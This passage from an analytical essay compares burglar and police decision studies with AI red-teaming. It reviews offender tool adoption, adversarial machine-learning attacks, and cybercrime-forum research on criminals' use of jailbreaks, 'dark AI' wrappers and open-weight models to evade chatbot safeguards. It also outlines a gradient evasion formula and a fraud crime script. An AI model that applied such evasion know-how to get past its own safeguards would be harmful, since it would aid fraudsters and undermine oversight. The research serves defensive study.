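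*Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars* (van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment most like a red-team exercise. In it, 172 Dutch university students imagined being burglars and walked around a virtual neighbourhood looking for a target, and 181 imprisoned burglars did the same search. Some people in each group met a resident talking on the phone in his front garden. He either ignored them, watched them, or asked whether he could help.

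Both groups found the neighbourhood less promising when the resident was there, and what he did made little difference, so the students got one important thing right. But burglars who met the resident found the area less attractive and thought they were more likely to get caught, while students who met him thought it would be harder to burgle. Neither group became significantly less willing to commit a burglary there and then.

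Burglars considered the neighbourhood as a whole easier to burgle than students did, but also less attractive, and they finished looking sooner. On a five-point scale of how likely residents were to respond to a burglary, for example by stepping in, burglars averaged 3.50 and students 3.22, so students playing burglars worried slightly less about the neighbours than real burglars did.

Researchers still use students as stand-ins for burglars. *It's better to be alone than in bad company* (2026) compares students who commit a virtual burglary alone with students who do it in pairs. The pairs spent longer on the burglary and gained less per person, but the paper recommends repeating the study with imprisoned burglars.

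### Prisoners, reasons and accuracy

Most of the burglars in these experiments were in prison, so they may be less skilled than burglars who are never caught. Kavanagh (2008), in the master's thesis *Modeling Burglars' Occupancy Decisions*, responds that few burglaries lead to an arrest, so a prisoner has usually got away with many. Burglars who are caught often blame a witness or police questioning rather than a badly chosen house. Van Sintemaartensdijk and colleagues add that most of their burglars were in prison for other offences, and cite a review that found similar decision-making inside and outside prison. Wright and colleagues also found differences between non-offenders and burglars who were still free, so imprisonment is unlikely to explain the main result.

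Prisoners also have to volunteer. In the Max Planck Society's *Raid through the suburbs*, a researcher who ran virtual burglaries with 160 people in Pennsylvania says that about 40% of the inmates he approached agreed to take part. Those who refused may have been warier, and might also have been more cautious in choosing a house to burgle.

Differences in age and education are harder to dismiss. In the Dutch experiment, the burglars were 33 years old on average and the students were 23. In the experiment with pairs of homes, graduate students may have added up all the cues because university had taught them to weigh all the evidence. If so, the difference in decision rules would have little to do with burglary. Education explains the difference in priorities less well, because police officers' priorities were closer to the graduate students' than to the burglars'.

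A more serious problem is that people may not know what guides their choices. Kavanagh showed 40 imprisoned burglars 20 photographs each and asked whether anybody was home. She then asked for their reasons and had them rate the importance of 16 features from 1 to 7. A visible security system got the highest average rating, 5.68, and a parked vehicle came fourth with 4.98. But when Kavanagh looked for the simplest rule that would reproduce each burglar's answers, the vehicle was the key feature for 70% of them and the security system for only one.

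The burglars gave better answers about particular houses. When asked why they had judged a house occupied or empty, they mentioned the vehicle first 55% of the time. The weights and rankings in the companion paper came from general questions, so they may reflect what burglars act on less accurately than the burglars' choices between pairs of homes do.

Experience can make it harder for burglars to explain their methods, because they may search a house without thinking about it. When Nee and Meenaghan (2006), in *Expert decision making in burglars*, interviewed 50 burglars, 45 had a predictable way of searching a house, and 37 described it without prompting in words that suggested they did it automatically. *Virtual Reality-Based Retrospective Think-Aloud (VR-RTA)* describes one way to help burglars explain what they do. Researchers tracked the eye movements of 200 imprisoned burglars in a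 virtual neighbourhood, then played each man a recording of his own tour and asked him to talk through it.

Virtual reality also lets researchers add an alarm or move a parked car and see whether burglars change their minds. McClanahan, Nagin and colleagues (2025) used it with imprisoned burglars in *How environmental features and perceptions influence the perceived risks and rewards* to test how the virtual surroundings affect the rewards and risks they expect.

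More experiments of this kind would help settle how much burglars care about alarms. The burglars who judged pairs of homes put the alarm first, and Taylor and Nee's burglars noticed missing security more than householders did. But *Learning on the job* concludes from other research that experienced burglars usually give security little weight, because somebody will have left a weak spot. So the evidence that burglars and police officers have different priorities is stronger than the evidence about what the burglars' priorities are.

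A police officer who gave exactly the same answers as the burglars would still have been wrong about more than a third of the homes. Kavanagh's researchers had knocked on each door after taking the photograph, so she knew which homes were occupied. The burglars were right 63% of the time. Since 62.9% of the homes they saw were occupied, they would have done just as well by answering "occupied" every time. Kavanagh points out that a burglar in the street, unlike one looking at a photograph, can listen or knock on the door.

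Whether such mistakes matter depends on what an officer is trying to predict. A burglar who wrongly believes that a house is empty may still try to enter it, so predicting which houses he will try requires knowing what he believes. To predict whether he will succeed, the officer also needs to know whether anyone is home.

None of the comparisons between burglars and police officers checked either group's answers against recorded burglaries. In a separate test, 28 police design specialists in England and Wales used the site plan of a ten-year-old housing development to predict where crime would occur. Their predictions had some success when compared with four years of police records, but the specialists varied widely in how many places they expected burglars to strike.

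### From burglary to AI misuse

AI companies can conclude from this research, with fair confidence, that working against offenders does not by itself teach people what offenders care about. Most police officers have probably met more burglars than most AI red teamers have met fraudsters. Company staff who review suspicious conversations see what a fraudster asked the chatbot to do, but not the tasks he never considered using it for. They may therefore have the same blind spot as an officer who visits only burgled homes and never sees the ones burglars passed over.

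Police officers differ from red teamers in an important way, because officers don't burgle houses, while red teamers do break into models and may learn as much about it as any criminal. Red teamers could be good at judging which jailbreak an attacker would find easiest but still misjudge whether he would want to use one. Their closest equivalent would be people who break into buildings legally, such as locksmiths, but no burglary experiment included them.

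The burglary studies also give little support to the idea that professionals imagine offenders as too clever. Police officers put ground-floor access first, and it is one of the simplest ways into a house. The studies don't show that the officers were projecting, either. The officers may have asked themselves what they would do as burglars, or they may have relied on the same common beliefs about burglary as the students. The results fit both explanations because nobody asked the officers which homes they would choose.

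A company could adapt the experiment with pairs of homes by describing pairs of chatbots by features such as price, writing quality in several languages, how often they refuse requests, and whether they require a phone number. Red teamers, office workers and convicted fraudsters would then say which chatbot in each pair a fraudster would be more likely to use. If red teamers gave the most weight to refusals and fraudsters gave the most weight to the phone number requirement, the company would have found a difference like the one between police officers and burglars.

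A company would still need to repeat the test for other crimes. Offenders without experience of burglary behaved differently from burglars even in the same virtual street, so what matters to a fraudster may tell a company little about someone who writes malicious software. A former offender hired as a tester would have the same limitation. Most of the experiments also studied how people choose or search a house, rather than whether they would commit a burglary at all. A fraudster with a working method must first decide whether a chatbot is worth learning to use.

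## How offenders took up new tools before generative AI

Criminals were deciding whether new tools were worth learning long before chatbots existed. Criminologists have a general account of how they decide, and security researchers have tested parts of it against records of computer attacks. Most of this evidence suggests that offenders keep using a method that works until it is no longer worthwhile, although a few have spent years developing new ones.

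### Why an offender would bother

In the 1980s the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Derek Cornish set out the rational choice view of crime, which treats an offence as a decision. The offender weighs the expected benefit against the effort and the risk of getting caught. They assumed that offenders decide in a hurry, with poor information, and settle for whatever seems good enough. A burglar might reject a house because it has an alarm, for example, without considering anything else about it. Clarke and Cornish also thought that each type of crime needs its own explanation, because burglars and fraudsters face different choices.

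On this view, an offender takes up a tool if the extra income, or the reduction in effort or risk, outweighs the expense and effort of getting and learning to use it. He doesn't value cleverness for its own sake, so a fraudster whose clumsy emails already fool enough bookkeepers may ignore a tool that would improve them.

Some offenders may want more than money. The subcultural account of crime, which Collier, Clayton and colleagues discuss in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, explains offending by boredom, alienation and the attraction of excitement. People often imagine hackers this way, as rebels who enjoy technically skilled work. Someone with that motive would find difficulty rewarding, so he might choose the same methods as a red teamer. But Collier and colleagues argue that the illicit economy has become industrialised, with shared infrastructure. *Crime is boring*, an earlier version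 of the paper, describes tedious maintenance jobs that now go to poorly paid contractors. A contractor who restarts servers all day has little reason to look for ingenious methods.

In 1994 Cornish proposed breaking each type of crime into a crime script, a step-by-step description that runs from preparation to getting away with the proceeds. A script makes it possible to ask which step a new tool would ease. For the fraudster who poses as a supplier with a new bank account, it might look like this:

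| Step | What the fraudster does | Would a better writing tool help? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Gets the use of a bank account in another person's name | No |
| Choose a target | Finds a company and one of its suppliers | A little |
| Look genuine | Registers an email address close to the supplier's | No |
| Make the request | Writes to the bookkeeper about the new account | Yes |
| Handle doubts | Answers her questions by email or phone | By email only |
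| Collect | Receives the payment before anyone reports it | No |
| Get away | Moves the money on and withdraws it | No |

Suppose a scammer emails 200 bookkeepers a month, four of them pay, and his borrowed bank accounts can take only four payments before the banks close them. If a tool doubled the number of emails he could write, eight bookkeepers would be willing to pay, but he could still collect from only four. If the tool instead made each email twice as convincing, he could send 100 and earn the same. In both cases the tool saves him work, but he needs more bank accounts to earn more.

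A red teamer who tests only whether a chatbot will write a fraudster's email could easily overestimate how much the chatbot adds to the fraud. A red teamer could also underestimate it if the fraudster has plenty of accounts and is limited by his poor English.

### How a new crime grows

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole types of crime in *Silicon den* (2021). They compare cybercriminals with entrepreneurs and describe six factors that determine whether a criminal technique spreads: preconditions for starting, barriers to entry, paths to scale, bottlenecks, weakness of the defence, and saturation.

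Ransomware keeps a victim's files scrambled until the victim pays, so its main precondition was a way to collect the money. In 1989, victims of an early ransomware program sent out on floppy disks were told to mail $189 to a box in Panama. Ransomware became a big business only after cryptocurrency let victims pay quickly across borders. The barriers to entry include getting a working program and a way into other people's computers. Gangs scaled up by lending their program to partners, who carry out the break-ins and hand over a share of the ransom.

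Ransomware gangs hit bottlenecks as they grow, because somebody has to negotiate with each victim and launder each payment. Defences stay weak when the gangs live in countries that won't extradite them and victims pay quietly. The gangs run short of new victims when they have already attacked most of the companies that would pay, or when enough companies keep good backups.

A new tool can make a large difference if it removes a barrier or bottleneck, but little difference if it improves a step that already works. A red teamer can understand this without knowing where the bottleneck is. Fraud investigators probably know that better than people who test models.

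Criminals also have trouble paying for innovation. On their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers point out that a malware gang can't raise venture capital, so it has to fund new products from its profits. They liken this to running a technology start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A gang funded this way can't easily spend two years on an idea that might fail.

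According to the same post, the people who steal bank passwords online are not the people who used to burgle houses, and they have different backgrounds and skills. This is another reason to be cautious about applying the burglary experiments to computer crime. Anderson and colleagues based their account on case studies and suggest that it may help predict which crimes will grow. Its six headings organise past cases well, but they can explain almost any success or failure afterwards, so its predictive value needs to be tested with forecasts made in advance.

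### Buying skill instead of learning it

Cybercrime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of ready-made criminal tools and labour to people who could not produce them. Someone who wants to knock a rival's website offline can rent a "booter", a service that floods the site with traffic. The customer needs to know where to find the service and how to pay, but not how it works. Other sellers rent out exploits, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, or install a customer's malicious software on computers they already control.

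This trade lets people specialise. Lusthaus (2025), in the Harvard National Security Journal, describes an industry of coders, entrepreneurs, managers, street criminals and their protectors, some of whom work together in what are effectively firms. His examples are DarkSide and REvil, the groups behind the 2021 ransomware attacks on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline and the software company Kaseya. Members of such a group may write the program without ever speaking to a victim, or move the money without knowing how to code.

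Buyers in this market can't assemble every crime from ready-made parts, and sellers also cheat. But where a service exists, a new tool has to compete with it. A beginner thinking of asking a chatbot for malware will compare the result with a program that other criminals already use and that may come with customer support.

News reports tend to make cybercrime seem less ordinary than it is. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, observe that almost every cybercrime is reported as a sophisticated attack, and they attribute this to the incentives of those involved. A company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the attacker was highly skilled, and a security firm can sell more protection against such an attacker. Collier and Clayton think this picture has distorted both criminology and security policy. It could also give red teamers the stereotype of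 the brilliant hacker found in films.

### Reusing old exploits

In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) assume that writing exploits is hard work and that attackers put it off while an old exploit is still profitable. Earlier research had found that attackers on the web were using about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. Security standards, by contrast, generally tell companies to fix every severe flaw in their software, on the assumption that somebody will eventually exploit it.

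In their model, an exploit loses value as owners update their computers:

machines still open after time *t* = *N* × *θ* × *e*^(−*λt*)

Here *N* is the number of possible targets, *θ* is the share that had the vulnerability at the start, and *λ* is how quickly owners update. If a million machines are vulnerable at first and owners fix 90% of them within six months, about 316,000 are still vulnerable after three months and 100,000 after six.

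The attacker can write a new exploit at any time, but should wait as long as

*C* ÷ *r* > [*δ* ÷ (*λ* + *δ*)] × (machines that only the new exploit can open)

where *C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* is the revenue per machine, and *δ* measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. Suppose that *λ* and *δ* are equal, so the fraction in brackets is one half, and that the exploit costs as much as 10,000 machines bring in. If it opens 30,000 new machines, the right-hand side is 15,000 and the attacker should write it now. If it opens 8,000, the right-hand side is 4,000 and he should wait. If it attacks the same version of the same program as the old exploit, the right-hand side is zero, because the old exploit already covers those machines.

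Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on data from the antivirus company Symantec, which recorded attacks on more than a million computers for up to three years. They compared pairs of attacks that reached the same computer at different times. If attackers avoid extra work, the second attack should most often exploit the same vulnerability as the first. Less often, it should exploit a vulnerability in a different version of the program, which lets the attacker reach new machines. It should hardly ever exploit a different vulnerability in the same version.

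Repeats of the same vulnerability were the most common kind of pair in all four types of software. The full predicted order held for browser plug-ins. For server software, the two less common kinds of pair were too close in frequency to rank, and office programs had no attacks on new vulnerabilities in other versions. Internet Explorer went against the prediction because attackers often used a second vulnerability in the same version. But a single pair of vulnerabilities caused this reversal, and attackers had avoided work there too, since the second exploit was essentially a rearranged copy of the first and took almost no work to write.

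Attackers were also slow to switch to new vulnerabilities. It took about 800 days after a first attack for a computer to become more likely to face an attack on a new vulnerability than on the old one. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploits.

These data can't show why attackers behaved this way. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of skilled people may write all the exploits and have no time to write more, though the researchers find this hard to reconcile with the many competing sellers on underground markets. Their fullest standard regression explained only about 13% of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks reached, which means that many things besides cost and delay must matter. The records also contain only attacks that Symantec's software recognised. Antivirus software recognises old exploits better than new ones, so reuse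 probably looks more common in the records than it was.

The data are more than a decade old and concern mass attackers, who go after any computer they can reach. Allodi and colleagues treat the specialised groups that pick a few valuable targets as a separate case. For ordinary offenders, though, the study gives red teamers a better starting assumption than that someone will exploit every weakness. An attacker with a working jailbreak will probably use it until it fails. A jailbreak may fail sooner than a software exploit, because a company can change its chatbot for every user at once without waiting for millions of people to install an update.

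### Attacks on machine-learning systems

Researchers had been attacking machine-learning models for years before companies hired people to jailbreak chatbots. Much of their work uses gradients. A spam filter turns a picture into a score, and the gradient lists how much the score would change with a small change to each pixel. An attacker who knows the gradient can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score:

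*x*′ = *x* − *ε* × sign(gradient)

Here *x* is the original picture as a list of numbers and *ε* is the size of the change. If the picture has three pixels, the gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) and *ε* is 1, the attacker lowers the first and third pixels by 1 and raises the second by 1. The score falls by roughly 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. In a real photograph, changes too small for people to notice can add up to a wrong answer.

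Researchers have published thousands of papers on attacks against machine-learning models. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and companies including Meta looked for signs that criminals use such attacks. They searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

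They then examined a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The tricks were simple. Twenty-five pages altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped it, and 16 left out the company's name. Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

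Apruzzese and colleagues admit they can't be certain that none of the 100 pages came from a gradient method, because only the attacker knows how he made a page. Their sample also has a selection effect, because they examined pages that made the detector unsure. A successful gradient attack might have made the detector confidently label a page harmless, and the researchers would never have seen that page. So the study shows that crude tricks were common and sometimes worked, but it provides weaker evidence that nobody used sophisticated ones.

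Facebook's defences suggest why sophisticated attacks on a single model may not be worth the trouble. A spammer has to get past four layers, which check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, spammer-like behaviour, and finally content that breaks the rules. Many academic attacks send a model thousands of slightly different inputs and learn from the answers. Facebook's first layer is likely to block that, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught him.

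Prizes and scoring rules can push red teamers away from realistic attacks even if they understand criminals well. A 2021 contest gave entrants 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would not flag them, and ties went to whoever had sent the detectors fewer queries. Four teams achieved perfect scores, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The two winners dropped a planned method that needed many queries after seeing that the leading team had used only a few hundred. They finished on the last day, while one person working alone finished on day 12 and came third. A criminal would probably prefer the quicker method.

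Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% dealt with images, while only 5% dealt with malicious software, phishing or network intrusion. Just 20% tested a real system.

Later authors have mostly agreed. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that many such attacks are too unlikely to justify expensive defences. Their 2023 preprint points out that academics staged some of the published "real-world" cases without malice, so it isn't clear who else would want to carry them out. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using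 gradients, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new evidence.

Real attackers may also lack the access that researchers give them. In 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked on AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions in published attacks. Of 16 papers on poisoning, which means corrupting a model's training data, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the data. But 71.6% of the practitioners said that outsiders had no access to their training data. The survey found a similar mismatch in how often an outsider could query a model, either to evade it or to steal a copy of it:

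| Number of queries | Evasion papers needing this many (of 11) | Model-stealing papers needing this many (of 40) | Practitioners allowing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

Most companies allowed either very few queries or unlimited queries, while most papers assumed a limit somewhere in between. The papers' attacks would still work against the companies with no limit. Grosse and colleagues found that all six types of attack they considered were possible against some companies, and concluded that researchers are too generous to the attacker but not entirely wrong.

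The researchers asked companies what access they allowed, but didn't ask criminals how they used that access. They also left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, though anyone with an account can use a public chatbot. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can even compute its gradients. Lack of access therefore can't explain why a criminal would avoid sophisticated attacks on chatbots. If criminals do avoid them, it is more likely because simpler methods are good enough.

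The gap between research and crime may have causes other than researchers projecting their own thinking onto offenders. Many researchers deliberately assume the strongest possible attacker, because a defence that survives this attacker should survive weaker ones. Conferences also reward new methods, so a paper on a simple technique such as blurring a logo would be hard to publish.

### Offenders who did innovate

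Some offenders have put great effort into new methods. The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010 and widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Its makers used several unpublished Windows vulnerabilities and knew the plant's control equipment in detail. The plant's controllers were not connected to the internet, so the usual methods would not have reached them.

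In 2021 the Israeli company NSO, which sells spyware to governments, had an exploit that could take over an iPhone through a message the owner did not need to open. Its engineers had built a small working computer out of the logic operations in an old image format. Like the makers of Stuxnet, they had salaries, time and customers who would pay a great deal for access to one particular target. State hackers also face little risk of arrest in their own country.

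The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had no state backing and no prospect of profiting from its weapons. In the early 1990s it recruited chemists and biologists, spent heavily on laboratories and built a plant to make the nerve agent sarin. Its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin are not known to have injured anyone. Its sarin killed people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Even then, the sect was inventive only in making the sarin. Its members released it on the subway by piercing plastic bags with sharpened umbrellas.

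Rational choice explains Aum less well than it explains fraud. A group that only wanted to kill many people could have used explosives, which are easier to make. But the sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, was fascinated by chemical and biological weapons and preached about a coming apocalypse, so he valued these weapons for more than the deaths they might cause. An attacker with such motives may keep working on a difficult method long after a fraudster would have given up.

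Ordinary criminals have innovated when their old methods stopped working. Allodi and colleagues mention that criminals who attack chip-and-PIN bank cards update their few exploits quickly, unlike attackers on the web. Drug traffickers had a similar problem with police wiretaps, and companies such as EncroChat sold them phones that sent encrypted messages and could erase everything when the owner entered a special code. A six-month EncroChat subscription cost about €1,500, and the network had roughly 60,000 users when French police broke into it in 2020.

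These innovators had people with specialised skills and money to spend before they saw any return. They also had a goal that easier methods could not achieve or, in Aum's case, a leader who cared about the method itself. So few famous cases can't show how common these conditions are. Investigators may never have noticed groups that tried something new and failed, and successful state hackers try to stay hidden.

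EncroChat's customers did not need the skills of the people who built its phones. A few capable sellers can equip thousands of buyers with no technical ability, so a red teamer can't assume that an unskilled criminal will have only crude tools. Members of cybercrime forums have discussed at length whether sellers could make something from generative AI that other criminals would pay for.

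## What cybercrime forums show about the use of generative AI

Cybercrime forums are message boards where people sell criminal tools, ask for advice and accuse each other of fraud. Members write mostly for each other, so their posts provide evidence about offenders that doesn't depend on what AI companies detect. Two large studies from 2026 used these posts to study how offenders were adopting generative AI.

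In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) describe two extremes of AI use in cybercrime. At one, a lone offender could buy a "crime gang in a box", a set of AI agents that runs a whole criminal business. At the other, which they call vibercrime, offenders save some time by having chatbots write code, but the business of cybercrime changes little. They found a little of both, mostly in small money-making schemes.

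### Choosing which threads to read

Hughes and colleagues searched a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts and chat messages for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding". They kept whole threads so that the replies would make sense. After dropping threads from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, they had 97,895 threads running to December 2025. Many had little to do with AI, because the search list also included everyday words such as "model" and "prompt". A computer program sorted the threads into 122 topics, of which only 11 were about AI.

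Two of the researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 at random from the different topics. A language model selected the other 2,603. The researchers had asked it to find threads about "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the code with little thought about how it works) and threads about using the same approach for hacking. They had also asked it to label any thread in which AI had helped somebody overcome a barrier or change how they worked.

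The model's labels were almost always wrong. It marked 106 threads as accounts of someone overcoming a barrier, and a researcher who trusted it could have reported 106 cases of AI making crime easier. A trial run on 100 threads had looked acceptable, but fewer than five of those threads had either of the two most important labels.

About 80% of the threads the model picked were relevant, but they gave a misleading picture. They were long, detailed discussions of vibe coding, because the researchers had asked for those. The random samples contained other uses of AI that were far more common but absent from the model's selection. A red team that looks only for help with hacking could make the same mistake, since it will find some and may never learn what most offenders ask for.

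Threads picked by a model still made up 81% of those the researchers read closely, so their view of what is typical is based mainly on the 600 random threads and more than 20,000 other discussions that one of them read.

### Beginners and skilled programmers

Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI had turned beginners into capable cybercriminals. Beginners could already get ready-made scripts, which their makers sell, or give away once the scripts stop working well. These are more useful to a novice than chatbot code he can't repair. One forum member explained that people without basic programming knowledge won't know which part of the code broke, and will struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it.

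Members who could already program got more out of chatbots. They used chatbots as they had used search engines and reference sheets, to understand error messages or write routine code. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts for handling email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Many of these success stories came from members' regular jobs and hobbies rather than from crime.

Up to December 2025, the researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability or make malware harder to detect. When one member posted instructions for disguising malware with the Chinese model DeepSeek, another joked that threat analysts could soon finish their work in an hour a day.

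Hughes and colleagues argue that newcomers join these forums as much for friendship and a hacker identity as for knowledge, and a chatbot that explains hacking offers only the knowledge.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, found similar opinions on forums with more experienced members. They read 163 threads posted on 21 forums between January and July 2025. Some of the forums, such as Exploit and XSS, are elite communities that admit people by invitation or after vetting. Dupont and colleagues judged that 32% of the threads showed expert knowledge of AI and 40% showed no knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use.

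One programmer in the sample argued that good malware still takes advanced knowledge, then admitted that he was probably trying to protect his job. Skilled members lose income and status if a chatbot can do their work, so their low opinion of AI is not neutral evidence. A member of a French forum, by contrast, called AI a weapon and was frightened that a beginner who could barely code might get hold of it.

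### "Dark AI" products

Some sellers advertise chatbots without safeguards, often claiming to have retrained them on hacking material. Hughes and colleagues call these "dark AI". The best known, WormGPT and FraudGPT, went on sale in July 2023. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) listed WormGPT at €109 a month and a competitor, XXXGPT, at $90. XXXGPT and two cheaper products just added a jailbreak prompt to somebody else's model. According to Hughes and colleagues, Lin's team found that 212 such services relied on only eight underlying ones. The team did get basic attack code and phishing emails out of them, so the products weren't all useless.

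Forum members often talked about dark AI, but mostly to ask for free access, speculate about the future or complain that the code didn't work. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had succeeded in using it to learn hacking or build a working tool. The apparent developers of one product took it off the market and complained that the press had exaggerated it. They said anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak.

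Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products across 50 threads, and 21 of them came up only once or twice. Forum members dismissed many as scams, and some feared that a seller would build in a back door to take whatever the buyer had stolen. A member of the XSS forum had seen news about GhostGPT everywhere but couldn't find the product, and asked whether it existed. Press coverage had created interest among criminals as well as defenders, so a count of forum mentions is a poor measure of the threat.

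Hughes and colleagues compare the enthusiasm for dark AI to other ways newcomers play at being hackers, such as installing a hacker's operating system. They report that discussion of these products has fallen since early 2024 and that forum members now talk more about jailbreaking mainstream models. In *AI-as-a-service*, Sandle (2026) likewise describes criminals trading prompts, deepfake tools and access to existing systems rather than building their own models. The security company ReliaQuest says this is because an effective hacking model is expensive to build and still unreliable.

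### Spam websites, bots and romance fraud

The most common uses of AI in the random samples were in schemes that already depended on volume. Some forum members ran websites that earned advertising money by ranking high in Google searches. One described copying doctors' names and addresses from a directory and having a language model turn them into sentences, which filled hundreds of pages, because the raw list would have looked too thin to carry advertising. Others sold e-books that ChatGPT had outlined and largely written, though the seller still had to paste the text together, edit it and add pictures. These schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

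AI was also making some of these schemes less profitable. Members complained that people now asked chatbots instead of searching, or read Google's AI summary without visiting the websites below it. The members responded by producing even more pages.

People who run fake social media accounts used AI to vary what the accounts wrote. Platforms catch bots partly by looking for repeated patterns, so varied text is harder to spot. Hughes and colleagues think this could become an important use, although it required a lot of manual work.

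Some romance fraudsters, and some people who pose as women in paid sexual chats, tried to use AI to talk to many more people at once. Others put more effort into a few victims, using AI for better pictures and more convincing replies. One man answered messages in a cloned voice and kept live deepfake video for the rare person who insisted on a call. But some forum members complained that they were losing victims to companion chatbots and that the remaining victims were growing more suspicious. A few advised others to stress that the woman was real and charge more for her.

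Red teamers may overlook this kind of dull, high-volume abuse because the requests look as harmless as the fake supplier's request for a fluent email. Malware is much easier to recognise as a violation, but the forum members in the random samples asked for it much less.

Researchers can overlook ordinary abuse too. Dupont and colleagues left out threads about making pornographic or non-consensual sexual images because these came mainly from low-level forums and seemed peripheral to a study of innovation, though they acknowledged that such images do serious harm. Hughes and colleagues included this material and quoted a 2023 advertisement offering fake nude pictures of any woman for $1 each, or 50 for $40.

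### Safeguards that cost time and money

A red team usually counts a safeguard as broken when someone gets past it. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally critical of the AI industry, found "compelling evidence" that safeguards, though beatable, hold back beginners. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and stopped working within a week or even a few days. Some switched to open-weight models, whose safeguards a company can't update remotely, but found the models slower and much less capable.

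How long a jailbreak lasts can decide whether a small scheme is worth running. Suppose a scheme makes $300 a week and needs a jailbreak that costs $100. That works out to less than $4 a week if the jailbreak works for six months, but a third of the scheme's weekly income if it works for only one week. These two cases would look the same in a red-team report that records only that the jailbreak succeeded.

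The trade in fake nude pictures also suggests that safeguards have some effect, because customers would not pay for pictures that any chatbot would make for free. In early 2026 Grok, the image generator on the social network X, began producing sexualised images of real people for ordinary users, and the scale of the abuse led to calls to ban the platform. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of these pictures on forums to measure how well safeguards work.

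Complaints about jailbreaks may make jailbreaking seem harder than it is. People who can't find a working jailbreak have good reason to post, but those who have one have good reason to keep quiet, because the company will block it once it becomes widely known. Offenders can also switch to a more permissive model. In 2025, members of the forums studied by Dupont and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was easy to manipulate and Claude was hard, and one claimed that Grok would supply a fraud method on request.

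### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their search to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. The extra seven months added about 77,000, nearly as many as the previous three years, although the archive may also have covered more forums by then.

The biggest change was in programming. From January, forum members took up vibe coding in large numbers, mainly with Anthropic's Claude, at about the same time as the software industry did. They mostly used it for ordinary code that any online business needs, rather than code specific to crime. Beginners complained that they still couldn't get anything useful out of it, and members with AI-written projects complained much more often that the code had become hard to maintain.

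Few members seem to have grown rich from this. A typical complaint came from someone who had finished building software with AI but couldn't find a way to make money from it. Others reported falling prices for programming work, and some supplemented their income from fraud with low-paid manual jobs. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found the same fear of losing work in its own analysis of forums. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually affect cybercrime most through unemployment, if skilled programmers lose legal work and turn to fraud.

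Jailbreaking remained a major concern, and the methods became more elaborate. Forum members had begun discussing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, but mostly for maintenance and running bots. They also talked much more about racks of mobile phones that make fake accounts look as if they run on real people's devices. More swindlers were selling other members access to Claude that the sellers didn't have.

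The abstract of an earlier, peer-reviewed version of *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* reported little evidence of widespread disruption in cybercrime as a whole, and suggested that even talk of vibercriminals might overstate what had happened. The later version limits the finding of little disruption to the technical side of cybercrime, and describes disruptive use of AI in bot farming, fraud and writing approach emails. It still concludes that AI has not helped beginners much.

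The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for earlier years. The researchers read 575 threads from the extended sample, and their language model had picked 548 of them, so no more than 27 came only from the other methods. They had warned that selecting threads this way overrepresents vibe coding, but they relied on it even more heavily to show that vibe coding had spread. Mentions of Claude, which were counted separately, also rose rapidly in early 2026, which supports their conclusion.

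### Where fraudsters on Dread mention AI

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examines which stages of fraud attract discussion of AI. The researchers collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a Reddit-like forum on the dark web. The posts date from February 2018 to January 2026. The researchers assigned each community to one of six stages, from learning technical skills to laundering the money, and searched for 32 AI-related expressions.

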